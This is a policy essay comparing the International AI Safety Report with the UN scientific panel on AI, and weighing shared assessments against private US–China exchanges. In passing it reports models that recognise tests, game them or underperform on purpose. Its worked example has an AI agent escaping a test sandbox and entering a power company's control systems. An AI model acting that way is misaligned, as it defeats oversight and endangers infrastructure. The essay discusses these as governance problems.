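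### Who reviews the drafts, and what governments may change

Outside specialists review early drafts of the Safety Report. The writers then send a combined draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers, chapter leads and Bengio incorporate comments "where appropriate". The government nominees provide "technical feedback only", and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. A government that dislikes a sentence can argue against it but can't remove it, whereas at the UN's climate panel governments approve the summary line by line.

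UN Panel members review their own work. The resolution lets them consult outside experts informally but doesn't require it, and they describe no outside review of the first report. They present the report as the basis for wider consultation later. Three staff from the United Nations University helped edit and draft it and took direction on content from the Panel, not from UN officials. The text represents a "broad consensus", and the Panel does not expect any member to endorse every point.

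The General Assembly cannot approve or amend the Panel's reports. It can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and United Nations transcripts include one such briefing. Its main leverage is that it may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate during a review in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Scientists who want the Panel to continue know that the governments reading their reports will make that decision.

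### Money and timetable

The UN General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. UN offices must support it from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may also contribute voluntarily, and the UN must disclose these contributions. In its first report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Fudan University said that rich countries and a few foundations are still the main funders of many international bodies meant to serve poorer countries and the public interest.

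The Safety Report lists no donors among its contributors and acknowledgements. Its secretariat has nine staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and the British state owns the copyright. Britain evidently pays a good part of the cost. The report therefore depends more on one government's goodwill than the UN Panel does, though Britain has no formal power over the text.

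Bengio's team has published a full report in each of the past two winters. The UN Panel produced its first report, a preliminary one, much faster. It first met in March 2026, held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and released the report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### What the 2026 Safety Report found

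Bengio and colleagues found that AI had improved quickly over the previous year, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN Panel later cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure would have been out of date by the summer.

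Safety testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures remained voluntary.

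The writers were more certain about some dangers than others. They considered AI-generated scams and fake intimate images well documented, although nobody had good figures on how common they were. Early studies showed no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Loss of control was the most uncertain of the major risks. The report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency for them to use that ability harmfully, and people deploying them where they could do so. The report judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. It noted that some experts considered human extinction plausible while others thought such outcomes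 implausible, and it did not choose between these views or give its own probability.

A negotiator could use this part of the report to identify which of the three conditions two governments disagree about, though the report would not settle the disagreement.

### What the UN Panel found

The UN Panel covered a much wider range of subjects in a shorter text. Its seven areas include health, farming, jobs, human rights, culture and child safety. It gave particular weight to the unequal distribution of AI. American sites held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and Chinese sites 15%. The Panel argued that poorer countries need the capacity to shape the technology, not just access to it.

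The Panel reported that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. Bengio told the press that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. These claims are easy to defend because they concern what researchers cannot prove, but they give governments no estimate of how likely the harm is.

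The Panel also listed questions it could not yet answer with confidence, including how far AI increases the risk that private groups will deliberately cause a pandemic, whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, and whether existing rules for governing AI are effective.

Bengio and Ressa stressed that the Panel makes no policy recommendations. Bengio said that recommending policies would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence (IPS, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). The Panel's report doesn't always keep to this. It states that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. An American official who already suspects the Panel of extending the UN's reach would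 probably see the remark about the platform as proof of it.

### How the two reports describe cyberattack

Both reports treat AI-assisted cyberattack as something that is already happening. They differ in how they express confidence about it.

| Question | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers use AI? | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups do | Criminals "have been documented" doing so |
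| Has AI made attacks larger or more severe overall? | "Remains uncertain" | No overall judgment |
| Can AI carry out attacks by itself? | It "cannot yet execute them autonomously" | New models find unknown flaws "autonomously"; no judgment on whole attacks |
| Do attackers or defenders gain more? | "Remains uncertain" | Depends partly on how far defenders adopt AI |

The Safety Report goes further in grading its claims. It rates AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money. It says AI's contribution to data theft is apparently limited and probably secondary to other causes. The report says it can't be more definite because attacks may appear to increase when defenders get better at detecting them, and because test results can mislead. For example, one AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest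 for school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

Much of the "strong evidence" comes from AI companies. In November 2025, for example, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Rival companies and foreign governments can't easily check such a claim, because only the developer can see its users' activity.

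The UN Panel relied on examples more than grades. Its main example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, too late for the Safety Report. Within weeks of testing, new models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used such models to fix 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel called this a 1,000% surge, or elevenfold, but by its own figures the number rose at least fourteenfold. An outside reviewer might have caught this minor error. The Panel concluded that the ability to find old flaws for defence could also be used to automate attacks faster than human teams can work.

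The reports differ partly because the Panel could draw on about six more months of evidence. But the Panel also didn't say how sure it was that more capable models would lead to more damaging attacks, though it could have. Officials designing the US–China incident channel would learn from the UN report what the latest models can do, but they would learn more from the Safety Report about which claims could support an agreement, despite its older evidence.

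### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Safety Report reaches governments through the nominees who comment on it and through the series of AI summits. The British minister responsible for AI wrote in its foreword that the February 2026 summit in India would showcase the report. At the launch of the UN Panel's report, Guterres said it was going to every government that morning, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The Panel had to present it five days later at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

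The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists an hour for the Panel on the first morning, immediately before a two-hour session for governments. Delegations therefore heard the scientists first, but they had had less than a week to read the report and consult their capitals.

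All UN members could take part. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE, reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher figure of more than 170 countries.

Tanner and colleagues reported that the United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. American officials attended the presentation of a body their government had voted against five months earlier, but only at the working level. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, spoke of the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

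In written consultations before the meeting, only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. Some participants in the July discussion credited the Panel's report with extending the UN's agenda from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate abstract.

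### What record the Dialogue left

Under the resolution, the co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the Geneva meeting on their own authority. Governments did not negotiate a joint text. The co-chairs found "four areas of emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. CADE lists human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the other recurring themes. These themes have little to do with incident alerts or the testing of unreleased models, which Washington and Beijing were to discuss that autumn.

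It isn't clear whether any government used the Panel's findings in Geneva. Neither Tanner and colleagues nor CADE mentions a state citing a particular finding, though both accounts are short and delegates may have done so in speeches they don't cover. Viola's remarks came close, but they supported the idea of a scientific baseline, not a specific conclusion. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, repeated the Panel co-chair's point that intelligence always brings power. That remark is more of a slogan than a finding, and she was speaking for the Assembly rather than a state.

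The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. This will give states wording to argue over and a reason to quote the Panel or dispute it. The resolution schedules no further Dialogue, although the Panel's members will serve until 2029.

Neither assessment has a formal route into the talks between the United States and China, but individuals provide some informal ones. Singer, who convenes Track 2 talks between the two countries, helped write the 2026 Safety Report. Yao, one of the report's senior advisers, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio. They can explain the findings to people who advise officials in Washington and Beijing, though the officials have no obligation to listen.

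## The view that a shared assessment should come before agreement

Officials in Washington and Beijing can negotiate without reading either assessment, but supporters of this view think that would be a mistake. They argue that governments cannot specify what each must do about a danger until they agree on what it consists of. They therefore want experts from many countries to establish what is known, and with how much certainty, before governments negotiate a response.

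### What its supporters argue

Guterres puts this order most plainly in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, his speech to the UN Panel's first meeting in March 2026. He said the Panel's work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts" and from there to workable solutions. He argued partly from his experience as a politician and diplomat, having seen how quickly fear takes hold when facts are missing or distorted, and how trust then breaks down. In February he had warned that "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins", with regions adopting incompatible policies and technical standards (UN News, 2026).

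Bengio is more guarded about what the science can achieve. He told reporters in July that truth and preferences are different kinds of things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", according to the United Nations transcript. He wants scientists to lay out the evidence and governments to decide what they want. But he also said, in the United Nations announcement of the Panel's report, "To act effectively, global policymakers must understand these systems."

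Pouget and colleagues call shared understanding a precondition of progress, but they rely on precedents from other fields that may not carry over to AI. They concede that the UN's radiation committee can work as it does partly because the science it assesses is fairly stable and it avoids the technology's economic benefits, and neither condition holds for AI.

None of these people asks governments to wait for certainty. Guterres released the Panel's preliminary report with the instruction "Do not wait." Bengio wants decisions that hold up whether AI progress stalls next month or continues at its present pace. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that consensus "could be as simple as agreeing on what we don't know". Without even that, leaders hesitate for fear of doing too little or too much. A list of open questions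 could serve as a shared assessment if both sides accept it.

### How an assessment could help negotiators

Negotiators need shared definitions, and they don't yet have them for AI. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) found no global consensus on what AI safety is or how to measure it. Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU all favoured rules based on levels of risk but defined the levels differently. China defined risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. An American and a Chinese official could both promise to prevent "serious AI risks" while one was thinking of a biological weapon and the other of a chatbot that spreads dissent. Guterres hopes that agreement on how to test systems and measure risk would let different countries' rules work together, according to Islands Business'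 *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count*. But assessors have been cautious about supplying definitions. Chatham House noted that the interim edition of Bengio's report did not push a single definition of AI safety.

An assessment may also help governments find out why they disagree. Bengio gave the example of economists who disagree about AI's effects. When they look for the reason, they typically find that they expect different levels of AI capability in a few years. Microsoft's Brad Smith made a similar point at an event covered in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*, saying that disagreements often come from the lack of a shared definition of the problem. Suppose two governments disagree about a testing rule because one expects a danger within a year and the other within ten. Evidence may help them agree. If they would still disagree with identical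 forecasts, they know they have to bargain.

Most governments cannot examine a frontier model themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that this was true of many advanced economies as well as poorer countries. It also cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. For them, an assessment may be the only detailed account of the technology that does not come from a company or a great power. UN News (2026) described the Panel's aim as letting countries act with the same "clarity" on a level playing field. Such an assessment matters more for the Global Dialogue or Britain's proposed Manchester Compact than for the US–China AI dialogue, because the United States and China both have excellent laboratories, though neither can inspect the other's.

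A leader who wants to act on a danger may need a reason that didn't come from a rival. In 2026 American and Chinese leaders each told their publics that warnings about AI served the other side. That accusation is harder to make about a finding by scientists from both countries. The UN Panel has American, Chinese and Russian members, and its co-chair Ressa said that its report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes no policy. She also described the findings as the minimum that all 40 members could accept, so a sceptic can't easily attribute them to the few most alarmed members. A shared assessment has these advantages only if a government already regards the experts as neutral, and the United States voted against appointing this panel's members.

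Finally, officials and scientists may gain from writing the text together. Pouget and colleagues consider building consensus politically valuable in itself, because the people involved also sit in other international meetings, shape policy at home or develop AI. An official who has spent weeks with foreign scientists on a paragraph about cyberattacks knows whom to call when one happens. Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to help write the UN's report, but Bengio, who also supports the view, defends the "clean separation" that the UN chose and cites the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as a warning. If Pouget and colleagues are right that writing together builds working ties, the UN Panel will create few of them.

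### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas supplied the theory behind this view. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how governments decide what they want when they don't understand the problem. Many theories of international relations assume that a state knows its interests and how best to pursue them, but Haas thought this assumption failed for problems like a suspected threat to the invisible ozone layer. Officials facing such problems turn to experts, whose account of causes and effects shapes what the state takes its interests to be. He concluded that states must reach some consensus about the nature and scope of a problem before they can agree on whether and how to deal with it together.

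Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Economists as a whole are a profession, but a school of economists who press for particular policies, such as the Keynesians, can be an epistemic community. An interest group may also share values and a project, but Haas expects it to carry on when evidence undermines its beliefs about causes, whereas he expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate.

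According to the theory, officials who face a problem they can't judge ask experts for advice. The experts explain the likely effects of each policy and who would win or lose, which rules out some options. Some of them take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas outlast the original alarm. If experts in several countries share the same beliefs, their governments can arrive at compatible policies without one of them forcing the others.

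Haas expects this only under certain conditions. Officials must be uncertain, and it often takes a crisis to make them notice how little they understand. The experts must agree, because officials tend to settle a question on political grounds when experts split into factions. The experts also need access to decision-makers, usually through advisory or regulatory bodies. Even then, the distribution of power between states limits how far governments follow their advice. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails.

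AI only partly meets these conditions. Officials are uncertain, and 2026 brought several shocks, including a break-in by an OpenAI agent to an Australian health agency's portal. But experts disagree on the gravest question, whether people could lose control of AI. The UN Panel also fits Haas's definition poorly, because its mandate bars it from having a policy project. The Chinese and Western scientists who proposed "red lines" in Beijing in 2024 come closer, because they agree on what to do as well as on what the problem is, but no government appointed them to make an assessment. The theory therefore supports committed networks of experts more than it supports the neutral panels that Bengio and Guterres defend.

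Researchers have also tested the idea of epistemic communities less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not developed much since Haas's special issue, and that most studies looked only at scientists and at single cases. A single case can show how experts influenced one agreement, but not how often equally respected experts had no influence.

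### Drafting a duty to notify, with and without an assessment

Suppose two hypothetical countries want to promise to warn each other within 48 hours when a frontier model causes a serious incident. Country A has plenty of advanced chips, and its companies train very large models that they keep on their own servers. Country B has fewer chips, and its companies train smaller models that anyone can download.

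A and B begin negotiating without a shared assessment. B proposes to define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This would cover ten of A's models but only one of B's. A proposes to cover any model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, which by A's tests would include six of B's. B objects that A designed the tests. Each side may have a sound technical argument, but the other can't tell it from a bargaining position. Eventually the drafters write that each country will report incidents involving "frontier models, as determined by that country", and both sign. A year later, attackers use one of B's downloadable models to shut down a port in A. B sends no warning because it has never classed the model as frontier, and A concludes that B has cheated.

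Now suppose that both countries had first accepted an assessment by experts from each. The experts found that training computation was a poor guide to hacking ability, because newer methods let small models match older large ones. They agreed on a set of test tasks and reported the results:

| Share of test tasks completed | Country A's models | Country B's models |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 8 | 5 |
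| At least nine-tenths | 4 | 1 |

They could not agree on whether any test measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The drafters can now define a frontier model by its score, leave biology to a review in two years, and argue about the pass mark, which A wants set at half and B at nine-tenths. Their interests still conflict, but they can settle on a figure in between, or A can accept B's figure in return for a 24-hour deadline. When the port shuts down, both can check whether the treaty covered the model.

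The example favours the view because it assumes an assessment that both sides accept. The UN Panel found no comparable evaluation standards for real models across jurisdictions and noted that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification. A dangerous model that recognised that it was being tested could also underperform and score below the mark.

Negotiators could also avoid the definition by listing the harms that require a warning, regardless of which model is involved. The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 allow this because they refer to incidents without limiting them to a class of model. Officials would still need to establish that AI had caused the harm, so this approach only postpones the need for shared technical judgment.

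### The objection that rivals disagree about interests

Critics can reply that great powers know the facts well enough but want different things. American and Chinese officials could both accept that advanced AI might escape human control, and each could still want to build it first. A reporter from the news agency AFP raised a related point with the Panel's co-chairs in July, saying that climate scientists had spent years explaining the science "and it didn't work". Bengio answered that governments have the Global Dialogue for deciding what to do, and that scientists are free to argue for policies outside the Panel. He did not explain in that reply why the science would influence a government that prefers to ignore it.

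Haas offers the better answer that interests depend partly on beliefs about facts. Imagine a government that values winning the AI race at 10 units and would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe. If racing adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units, so racing is worthwhile. If it adds two points, the expected loss is 20 units, and racing is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is one percentage point. Two rivals with the same values can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about how much risk racing adds. If an assessment persuades both that it adds more than one point, each gains from a deal in which both slow down, though each still has to worry that the other will cheat.

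The same arithmetic also works against the view. If evidence persuades both governments that the added risk is only a tenth of a point, they will have a shared assessment and a shared reason to race. Haas mentions a similar case, in which efforts to reach international commodity agreements collapsed after new knowledge showed that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Assessors also don't currently supply the most important number, the probability of loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues gave none. Both governments already know what they want on access to advanced chips.

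Supporters can cite the Cold War as evidence that ideas spread between rivals. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating an international understanding of nuclear arms control. The community was a collection of factions with some common ground, which is encouraging for a field as divided as AI. But it was a national community whose ideas spread abroad, so the case is better evidence that rivals can come to share an idea than that they need a formal international assessment to do so.

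### What would count for or against the view

If rivals who lacked a shared understanding reached even one substantial agreement, that would disprove the claim that such understanding is strictly necessary. The US–China incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions might seem to qualify, but supporters can answer that both are still too vague to be substantial. That answer is fair only if they say in advance what would count as substantial. A reasonable standard would be an agreement that defines which models or events it covers, precisely enough for the parties to tell when one of them has broken it. If the view is right, Washington and Beijing won't reach such an agreement until they accept a common account of the evidence.

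If this view is right, other effects would appear sooner. Governments would make faster progress on cyberattack, which both assessments cover, than on military AI. Their drafts would borrow the assessors' tests and categories. Officials would change their positions after a report appears, especially those from countries without laboratories, who had the least information beforehand.

Haas describes how researchers could check for such effects by tracing which experts reached which officials, comparing governments where the experts were active with those where they were not, and looking for options that officials dropped as a result. They could soon do this for AI, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises on its *Preliminary Report* page to produce another annual report to inform the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Researchers could record governments' positions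 beforehand. If delegates then quote only the findings that suit those positions, the case for putting a shared assessment before agreement will be much weaker.

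## The view that governments should start with limited private exchange

Supporters of private exchange doubt that the United States and China can wait for a shared assessment. They want the two governments to start with a smaller step, privately comparing how each tests its most capable models and what it does when one misbehaves. They do not oppose international panels of scientists, but they think rivals who distrust each other will learn more, and sooner, from talks that commit neither to anything.

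### Talks without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) set out a plan of this kind for the Brookings Institution in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, two months before the new talks began. They want technical specialists from government agencies to meet regularly without negotiating an outcome. Each side would describe how it identifies, tests for and reduces dangers, then decide for itself what to adopt. They call this "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie. China, for example, would test a model because its own officials thought the test worthwhile, regardless of what the US did.

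Supporters of this view cite the 2024 statement in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. They think Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had his own reasons for keeping humans in charge.

The short agenda would cover cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could wreck critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls on chips, where each side suspects the other of using safety as a cover. They would also leave out Chinese access to American models, which has become too contentious in Washington. Officials could discuss how to secure models that anyone can download, but the Americans should not press China to stop releasing them. Almost all Chinese models are of this kind, so Beijing would see such pressure as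 an attempt to hold back its industry.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also wants to begin with testing and rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety". He compares the tests to crash tests for cars, except that a model keeps changing after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. He thinks China is readier for this conversation than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. If laboratories in rival countries can reach similar results separately, their governments can compare those results without waiting for a panel, though Clark's remark about a single laboratory is weak evidence that they can.

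Xiao proposes a wider agenda based on the three groups of risks in the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Xiao expects the quickest progress on misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments could draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations. So even a plan for private talks can depend on an earlier formal assessment to classify the risks.

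Xiao also advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. But Washington tightened the chip rules in November, days before the Shenzhen summit. Chips can affect the talks even when they are off the agenda.

Some Americans want more than an exchange. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he objected because the two sides perceive the risks differently and negotiators lack the necessary data. Supporters of a shared assessment could answer that it is meant to fix both problems.

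The agreement the two governments made in September is close to the Brookings plan, since they promised to exchange views and accepted no limits. This is good evidence that they find such an arrangement acceptable, but it is too early to tell whether it makes anyone safer.

### Why secrecy might help

Suppose a Chinese official wonders whether the US government would accept a rule that companies must report an escaped AI agent within a day. If the official asks in public, people will treat the question as a Chinese proposal. American newspapers will speculate about what China is hiding, Chinese companies will object, and a US refusal will look like a defeat. In a closed meeting, the official can raise the idea as a hypothetical, hear the answer and drop the idea. An American official can reply that three days might work, then withdraw the offer a month later when companies complain, without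 having to explain the change to Congress.

Admitting a mistake in public is harder still. In the spring of 2026, a faulty intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese merchant ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). If they had boarded it, Beijing would have needed to hear quickly that the order rested on a chatbot's error. An American official could admit this much more easily on a private line than at a press conference.

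But even if an admission is kept from the public, the rival government still hears it. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July that without talks Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say nothing in them.

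Secrecy therefore helps most with weaknesses that both sides share. Neither country has a reliable way to test a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and neither gains much from the other's failure to find one. But a rival could exploit a gap in the safeguards of one particular model. Singer similarly would let the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. He would not let them reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge in fields like biology that developers feed into models.

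### What scientists do in private talks

In Geneva in 2024, American specialists met Chinese diplomats who, according to Singer, wanted export controls lifted. To avoid this mismatch, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts from its own agencies.

Such experts can stop officials from misunderstanding each other. If the Chinese side reports that a model failed 95 of 100 attempts to break into a test network, an American official may conclude that the model is safe. An engineer in the delegation would ask how long each attempt lasted, whether the model had hacking tools, and whether it could have recognised the test. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, the model had no hacking tools, and it might have recognised the test, the result is weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do with the same model.

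Unlike an international panel, a government adviser can answer within minutes and read classified material. But advisers work for one side, so the other has little reason to trust them, and if the two teams of engineers disagree, there is nobody neutral to judge. Companies and universities also hold much of the knowledge, while governments hold the power to act. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Singer wants American officials to consult frontier AI developers, partly so that they don't give away secrets by accident, but adds that officials should keep the companies' interests in mind. A company's engineer may know about a failure that the company would rather not discuss.

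Scientists can also meet without officials. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on earlier dialogues and research on Track 2 diplomacy to advise people who organise such meetings. They want participants to work out technical questions together instead of negotiating. They suggest a fairly neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland, and a rule against revealing who said what. Experts from third countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. A glossary of key terms helps with translation, and writing it gives people from both sides a first joint task.

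Guest and colleagues also describe ways such a meeting can do harm. Participants may pick up ideas for building more powerful systems, so organisers should keep the discussion conceptual. Officials at home may suspect participants of conducting their own foreign policy. A secret guest list makes it easier for some people to come but can make the meeting less credible. Organisers may compromise by naming only some of the guests. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing a summary afterwards. Developers in each country may skip safety measures because they assume the other side will too, and they could learn otherwise from the summary.

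It is hard to prove that ideas pass from these meetings into official talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, proposed a military hotline for AI incidents in September 2026. Bessent proposed his alert system later that month. But *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) had argued for a hotline two years earlier, so Bessent's staff could have found the idea in several places.

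### An AI agent breaks into a foreign power company

An incident channel is the most concrete thing private talks could produce, but the two sides would have to settle a lot in advance, as a worked example shows. The example is close to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed, in which their software broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, as Biddle reported.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent overnight in a sealed environment. The agent escapes, and by 2:00 it is inside the network of a Chinese electricity company. It has copied some files and reached the computers that control substations, but has not switched anything off. At 2:40 Chinese engineers notice a very fast intruder using American internet addresses.

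Both governments first need to agree that the channel covers this event. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The escape was unexpected, but with the lights still on, officials could disagree about how dangerous it was. Karson and Koh would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, and at 2:40 Beijing doesn't know whether the escape is one. The rule would work better if every such event counted as an incident until someone had good evidence that a government ordered it.

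The threshold for a warning has to rest on facts that people can establish in the first hour, which rules out the eventual damage. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, and Jiang names energy, finance and healthcare. The governments could agree that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a company's control system in any listed sector requires a warning, whether or not it has done harm, but that entry into the company's billing records does not. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation rules cannot work without agreed incident types and severity scales, and finds these least developed for poorly understood harms, including loss of control.

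The American government can then make the call only if the company notices the escape and reports it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers this a basic flaw in copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987 to exchange messages about arms control. Those centres carry information about weapons that governments own, whereas private companies build frontier AI and American rules leave much of the reporting voluntary. Some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because companies reported them, in some cases months later. Al-Sayed calls such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. Al-Sayed is right that a government cannot warn anyone about an escape it hasn't heard of, but "pointless" goes too far for this example, because the Chinese could call first and the American government could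 then question the company.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department should run the American side, with help from the American AI safety institute. China's foreign ministry and its Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, would run the Chinese side. They prefer civilian agencies because political crises disrupt military contacts most easily. That seems right for a break-in at a power company. If the agent had entered a military command network, officers would need the message, and Jiang's military hotline would make more sense.

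Quick replies are difficult because of how the Chinese government works. Karson and Koh write that a call on the existing military telephone line requires 48 hours' notice. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote that Chinese officials don't want to communicate with Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Yet AsiaOne reports that leaders might have only minutes to judge an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network.

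The two sides could get around this by acknowledging a message first and answering it later. A duty officer might have 15 minutes to confirm receipt, using words that leaders had approved in advance. Engineers might then have two hours to exchange technical facts, and ministers a day to respond. The exact times matter less than the duty officer being able to confirm receipt without asking permission.

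No message can prove that the break-in was an accident. Suppose the Americans announce that the company will shut the agent down at 4:10, and the intrusion stops then. This shows that the Americans can control the agent, but they could also do so if the break-in were deliberate. It would be better evidence if the company listed every machine the agent entered and every flaw it used, so that Chinese engineers could fix the flaws. A government that planned to break in again would be reluctant to disclose them, though it could withhold one. Labels on the traffic are very weak evidence, because attackers who use AI agents may disguise their activity as authorised security scans, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026).

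Karson and Koh would keep questions of blame out of the channel, so that it carries only technical facts and each government draws its own conclusions. This is sensible for the first few hours after an incident. Afterwards the two sides would need to find out what went wrong. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue that includes a joint review after each incident. If engineers from both countries carried out the review, it would be a small scientific assessment, except that the public might never see it.

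### Other countries are shut out

Two governments that meet in private can settle matters that affect everyone. For example, the Australian health agency whose portal an OpenAI agent entered in June would not have been included in a private line between the US and Chinese governments.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the dialogue could grow into a network of specialised regulators from many countries, as long as it made no rules. Singer accepts that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be global, but thinks the United States and China must lay the foundation. Karson and Koh favour starting with two governments because each additional one brings its own agenda.

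These are good replies about testing methods, since few countries have frontier models to test, but they are less convincing about warnings. An escaped agent can harm a country that has no AI industry, and Washington and Beijing could send alerts to other governments without including them in the talks.

### Nobody can check what the other side reports

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because the September agreement gives neither side a way to check the other. Such measures are voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, the lack of verification limits the agreement but does not make it a failure.

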